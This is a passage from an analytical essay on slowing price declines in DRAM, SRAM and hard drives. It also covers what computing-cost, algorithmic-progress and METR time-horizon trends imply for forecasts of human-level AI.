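Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that the boom looked like every other memory cycle, only bigger. "This too will pass," he said. Patel and colleagues agree that earlier booms turned to bust within a year or two, but expect this one to last longer. Past cycles support Shih on the direction of prices, if not on the timing. However, a return to October 2025 prices would restore only the slow trend of the previous 15 years,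 because a glut doesn't make the capacitor easier to shrink.

### SRAM

Muehlhauser and Rieber did not explain why SRAM prices began falling more slowly. SRAM cells have no capacitor to shrink, but they have reached a different limit.

A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form a pair of switches that hold each other in position, and the other two connect the pair to the rest of the chip. The two halves of the cell have to match closely. In very small transistors, random differences in the material can make one half stronger than the other, and the cell may then lose its bit when read or fail to change when written. Designers of other circuits can save space by rearranging the transistors, but SRAM designers had already packed the cell about as tightly as they could.

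TSMC's densest SRAM cell covers about 0.021 square micrometres in its N5 process, which went into production in 2020. The cell is the same size in N3E, the main version of the next generation, N3. In N2, which followed in late 2025, it covers about 0.0175 square micrometres. The number of bits that fit in a given area therefore grew by only 20% in more than five years, or less than 4% a year.

Area per bit is a better measure of SRAM's progress than retail price, since few people buy SRAM by itself. A processor's designer pays for the area it occupies, at the going price per square millimetre of silicon. With 20% more bits in the same area, the cost per bit falls only if the price per square millimetre rises by less than 20%. Newer processes cost considerably more per wafer, so SRAM may well have become more expensive per bit.

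### Did the floods stop hard drives from getting cheaper?

The price of a gigabyte of hard drive storage fell from over $1 million in 1981 to less than $0.05 in 2011, according to Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives*. That is an average fall of about 43% a year. The yearly percentage fall is called the Kryder rate, after Mark Kryder, a former research chief at the drive maker Seagate.

Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote that the Thai floods of October 2011 had slowed this trend, "at least for now".

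The floods destroyed 40% of the world's capacity to make hard drives, according to *Patting Myself On The Back* (2017), a post on DSHR's Blog, where the engineer David Rosenthal writes about long-term data storage. Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, paid about $130 for a 3-terabyte drive in September 2011. Two months later the same drive cost $249. The company began buying external drives and removing them from their cases, and it asked friends, family and customers to buy drives for it. Industry observers had expected the market to recover within a year at most, but Backblaze did not get back to its old price of $0.044 a gigabyte until September 2013.

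Rosenthal argues that the slowdown began in 2010, before the floods. He estimates that by 2014 storage cost more than seven times what it would have cost if the old trend had continued from 2010. In *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, he reports an analysis by IBM's Georg Lauhoff and Sassan Shahidi that supports this date. It shows that growth in density, the number of bits that fit on a given area of disk, slowed dramatically around 2010, to about 11% a year. The floods cannot explain a slowdown in density that began the year before them and continued long after the factories had reopened.

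Backblaze's prices don't show exactly when the slowdown started. It paid $0.114 a gigabyte in 2009, so its costs fell by about 30% a year up to September 2011, which is slower than the 30-year average but still fast. The slowdown is clearer in the later prices. Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* says that the crisis affected the market into 2013 "before things got back to normal". Supply did recover, but prices did not resume their earlier rate of decline. By November 2022 Backblaze was paying $0.0144 a gigabyte, a fall of only about 12% a year since September 2013. That is close to what density growth of 11% a year would produce on its own.

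If prices had kept falling by 30% a year from September 2011, a gigabyte would have cost about $0.0008 in November 2022. The actual price was about 18 times higher. If the floods had just paused the decline for two years, and prices had then fallen at the old rate, a gigabyte would have cost only about twice the projected $0.0008. The slower decline after 2013 accounts for the remaining factor of nearly nine.

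So the floods explain the price spike and about two lost years, and that part of Muehlhauser and Rieber's explanation holds up. But the floods do not explain why prices fell so slowly afterwards. In price data that ended in early 2014, a slow recovery would have looked much like a lasting slowdown.

Backblaze makes the slowdown hard to see by describing the whole fall from 2009 to 2022 as 0.52% a month. It divided the total fall of 87.4% by the number of months, which ignores compounding. A price that fell 0.52% each month would have dropped by only about 58% over the period. The correct rate is about 1.2% a month, or 14% a year.

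A lower Kryder rate matters most to anyone who has to keep data for a long time. Rosenthal calculates how much an archive would have to invest today to pay for storing data forever, and finds that the amount climbs rapidly once the rate drops below about 20%. In a simplified version of his calculation, this year's storage costs $1, prices fall by a fraction k (the Kryder rate) each year, and money earns interest at rate r. The archive then needs 1 + q + q² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − q) dollars, where q = (1 − k) ÷ (1 + r). With interest at 2%, that is about $2.40 at a Kryder rate of 40% and $8.50 at a rate of 10%.

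A drive stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Growth in density slowed because smaller bits need smaller grains, and heat can flip the magnetism of very small grains and erase the data. Makers can use a material that is harder to flip, but then the drive's write head is too weak to record on it. Heat-assisted recording solves this with a laser that briefly heats the spot where the head is writing. Seagate began to deploy it 23 years after first demonstrating it, according to Rosenthal's *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, and has shipped such drives in quantity only since early 2025. Rosenthal thinks these drives could speed up the growth in density.

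Weaker competition may also have kept prices up. Around the time of the floods, Seagate bought Samsung's drive business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's, which left Toshiba as the only other maker. In 2013 Backblaze wondered whether absorbing these purchases had slowed the recovery. By 2022 it had concluded that nobody could say what drives would have cost without the mergers.

That year Backblaze forecast that a gigabyte would reach a stable street price of one cent by mid-2025. This required prices to fall about 13% a year, roughly in line with the recent trend. If prices got that low, they can't have stayed there long. In September 2025 Western Digital announced that it was raising prices on all its hard drives because of "unprecedented demand", and customers were waiting more than a year for the largest models. AI companies wanted cheap space for training data and old versions of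 their models, and hard drive makers had reportedly added little production capacity in a decade. By June 2026 Rosenthal was describing hard drive prices as "skyrocketing", this time without a flood as the cause.

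## What do these trends imply for forecasts of AI?

Muehlhauser and Rieber drew no conclusion about AI from their charts, but others were using such trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 2017, AI Impacts explained that computing power per dollar had grown so regularly that forecasters extended the trend to estimate when the hardware for "an AI mind" would become cheap. Grace (2017), who wrote up the project's findings, pointed out that people often assume hardware will keep getting cheaper at the usual rate, although anyone can check. She checked and found that the rate had slowed sharply.

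### From the price of computing to a date

A forecaster who reasons this way estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need, what that computing costs today, and what somebody would be willing to pay for it. Dividing today's cost by the acceptable cost gives the required fall in price. Then:

years = tenfold time × log₁₀(required fall in price)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold price falls needed. Suppose the computing would have cost $10 trillion in 2014 and a company would pay $10 billion. The price has to fall 1,000-fold, which is three tenfold falls. That takes 12 years, until 2026, at the rate in the 2014 data (tenfold every 4 years); about 25 years, until about 2039, at Epoch AI's 2022 rate; and 36 years, until 2050, at the rate Grace found (tenfold every 12 years).

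An error in the amount of computing needed changes a forecast less than one might expect. If the AI needs ten times as much as the forecaster thought, the forecast date is later by the time computing takes to grow tenfold. An error in the growth rate affects the whole wait, so it matters more the further away the goal is.

### How well past trends predict

In 2011 Nagy and colleagues tested whether long-run progress in information technology had been exponential. They took six series from the Koh and Magee dataset that Muehlhauser and Rieber later extended. The series covered storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured both with and without accounting for cost, and five of them began in the nineteenth century. They kept only the data points that set a new record and fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case. All six series bent upwards on a logarithmic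 chart, and the team could reject a plain exponential for each.

The upward bend in past trends doesn't mean forecasters should assume it will continue. The fitted curves reach infinity at a definite date, which is physically impossible. Two exponentials joined at a break, or Kurzweil's double exponential, fitted the past about as well, and the models' extrapolations "diverge wildly". The data also came from a 2006 paper, so they include little of the slowdown in CPUs.

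A better test is to forecast costs for years that were not used to fit the curve. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, which Muehlhauser and Rieber cite. They collected 10 to 39 years of costs for each of 62 technologies. For each technology, they chose a past year, fitted a formula only to the data available by then, and compared its forecasts with the actual later costs.

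They tried six formulas. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, did best. A formula in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did almost as well, because production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two formulas nearly equivalent. A formula that combined them fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one of the two simple formulas misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction. Basing forecasts on production instead of dates therefore offers little protection if a trend breaks.

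Nagy and colleagues also found that information technologies improve faster than other technologies but follow the same kind of curve. The costs of beer production and offshore gas pipelines, for example, fell exponentially, but slowly. This is evidence against the idea in the popular books that a technology improves exponentially because it is digital.

Their forecasts had wide margins of error. For household solar electricity, they projected a cost of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

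Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift:

this year's log price = last year's log price + average yearly change + random shock

A bad year is a temporary departure from a straight line fitted to the data, but in a random walk it permanently changes the starting point for all later years, so shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of the random walk, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the average rate. For a forecast ten years ahead, the sum is about 13 with 30 yearly changes and 30 with five.

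Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew about as the theory predicts, once they allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years. But they had first removed 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling over the full record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to remove, so the test probably makes extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is.

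DRAM is a harder test because its later prices are known. In Farmer and Lafond's data, its price fell by about 36% a year on average, with large swings. For the 15 years from late 2010, their formula gives a central forecast of about 850 times as much memory per dollar, with a 95% range from about 8 times to about 90,000 times. The actual gain by October 2025 was about threefold, or a little over fourfold after inflation, which is below the bottom of that range. One miss is weak evidence against the method, since a 95% range should fail one time in twenty and DRAM was already known to have slowed. But the formula assumes that the underlying rate of progress stays constant, and DRAM's did not.

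### Where Cotra's forecast went wrong

The best-known forecast of AI from computing trends is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker where Muehlhauser works. People usually call it Biological Anchors, because she estimated the computing that human-level AI would need from biological yardsticks, ranging from the human brain to all the computing done by animal brains over the course of evolution. To estimate when such AI would arrive, she projected the price of computing, the money that companies would spend on it, and the efficiency of algorithms. Her central estimate was the early 2050s.

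Cotra assumed that computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years, almost exactly the rate that Epoch AI measured for GPUs two years later.

Cotra's large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements. Better algorithms tripled the value of each unit of computing every year, whereas Cotra had assumed growth of about 30%. The computing used in the largest training runs also grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Together, these increased "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with about 3.6 under Cotra's assumptions.

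Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on one paper, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. Efficiency therefore grew by about 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for human-level AI. Her reasoning was plausible, but later research found that algorithms instead improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

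In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extended version of her model that also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the central date for human-level AI was 2030. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a success for the method because 2030 matches current opinion, but opinion is a poor test of a forecast. Nobody yet knows how much computing human-level AI needs, and an error in that estimate could cancel an error elsewhere in the model.

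The retrospective is more convincing about uncertainty. Cotra had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already objected in 2022 that her model used single values for the rates of progress when it should have used ranges that change over time. Farmer and Lafond's work supports this objection, because even a correctly estimated average rate leaves a wide spread of outcomes after a decade or two.

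### Price, spending and algorithms

The table below uses Epoch AI's figures to separate the growth of effective compute into parts. The lower value for computing per dollar is Epoch AI's 2022 rate, and the higher is its rate for 2023 to 2025. Dividing the 3.6-fold growth in computing by these values gives the part that comes from spending and longer training runs. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply.

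| Driver | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 12% to 17% |
| Spending and longer training runs | 2.4 to 2.7 times | 37% to 42% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 times | 46% |
| All together | 10.7 times | 100% |

Price-performance, the trend that the 2014 post examined, is the slowest of the three. If human-level AI requires a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3 used, roughly the gap in Cotra's model, then effective compute growing 10.7 times a year would reach that level in about 12 years. At the 3.6 times a year that Cotra expected, it would take about 22 years. Cheaper computing alone, with price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, would take a century.

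A forecaster who looked only at hardware prices would therefore have greatly underestimated AI progress, even with a perfect estimate of the price trend. For the same reason, the rise in memory prices and chip rents in 2026 matters less as long as companies keep raising their budgets.

Companies can't keep increasing their spending on training 2.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a company that spent $1 billion this year would spend about $9.5 trillion a decade from now. If spending stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before, effective compute would grow 4- to 4.5-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress might slow as well, since researchers need computing to test new algorithms.

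People who use AI pay to run a model rather than to train it, and the price of running one has fallen much faster than hardware prices. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues combined models' test scores with the prices providers charged between April 2024 and October 2025 to calculate what it cost to run each model through a whole test. They estimated that, among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

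To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline, a factor of about 3 a year, to better algorithms. That agrees with Epoch AI's figure, although that figure is for training.

Individual rates differed widely from the average. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of about 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest. On a software engineering test, Gundlach and colleagues had so little data that they could not rule out zero progress. Although a given level of AI performance quickly becomes cheap, the best available performance does not. Running the tests on new models cost as much as before or more, because those models were larger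 and reasoned at greater length.

### Trends in what AI can do

Forecasters now also extrapolate measures of AI's abilities, which does not require guessing how much computing power human-level AI needs. The most popular measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

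METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already put the growth at tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November.

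Progress sped up even more sharply in pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

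gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offered a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argued that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the steep stretch is a one-off recovery, and extending it would be a mistake. Hard drive prices in 2014 posed the opposite problem, since a slow stretch might have been temporary.

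Other measures add to the doubt. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability do not show the same break. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not capture the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

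### Should forecasters extend these trends?

One argument for extrapolating trends is that the alternatives have a poor record. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Cotra's case is also partly encouraging, because progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends and her main error was in the slope of one of them.

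Another argument is that exponential growth makes errors in a trend's level fairly harmless. A time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would shift that date by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled humans on the harder tasks.

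The trend could also get steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) argues that this makes a self-reinforcing acceleration more likely, since better models do more of the research that produces better models.

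The cause of the speed-up is in dispute, however. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that progress roughly doubled in speed once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have been late to the large-scale reasoning training that had sped up OpenAI, in which case its acceleration is no sign of a feedback loop.

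The strongest evidence against extrapolating is that METR's time horizons come largely from tasks where a computer can check the answer, which developers can train models to do by trial and error. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

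In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the horizons OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any given horizon by only about 18 months at the current doubling time. But Naam also found that the gap is growing, so horizons in real work are doubling more slowly. If those horizons start at 1/33 of the extrapolated length and double every seven months, they reach a working year in 2033 instead of 2028.
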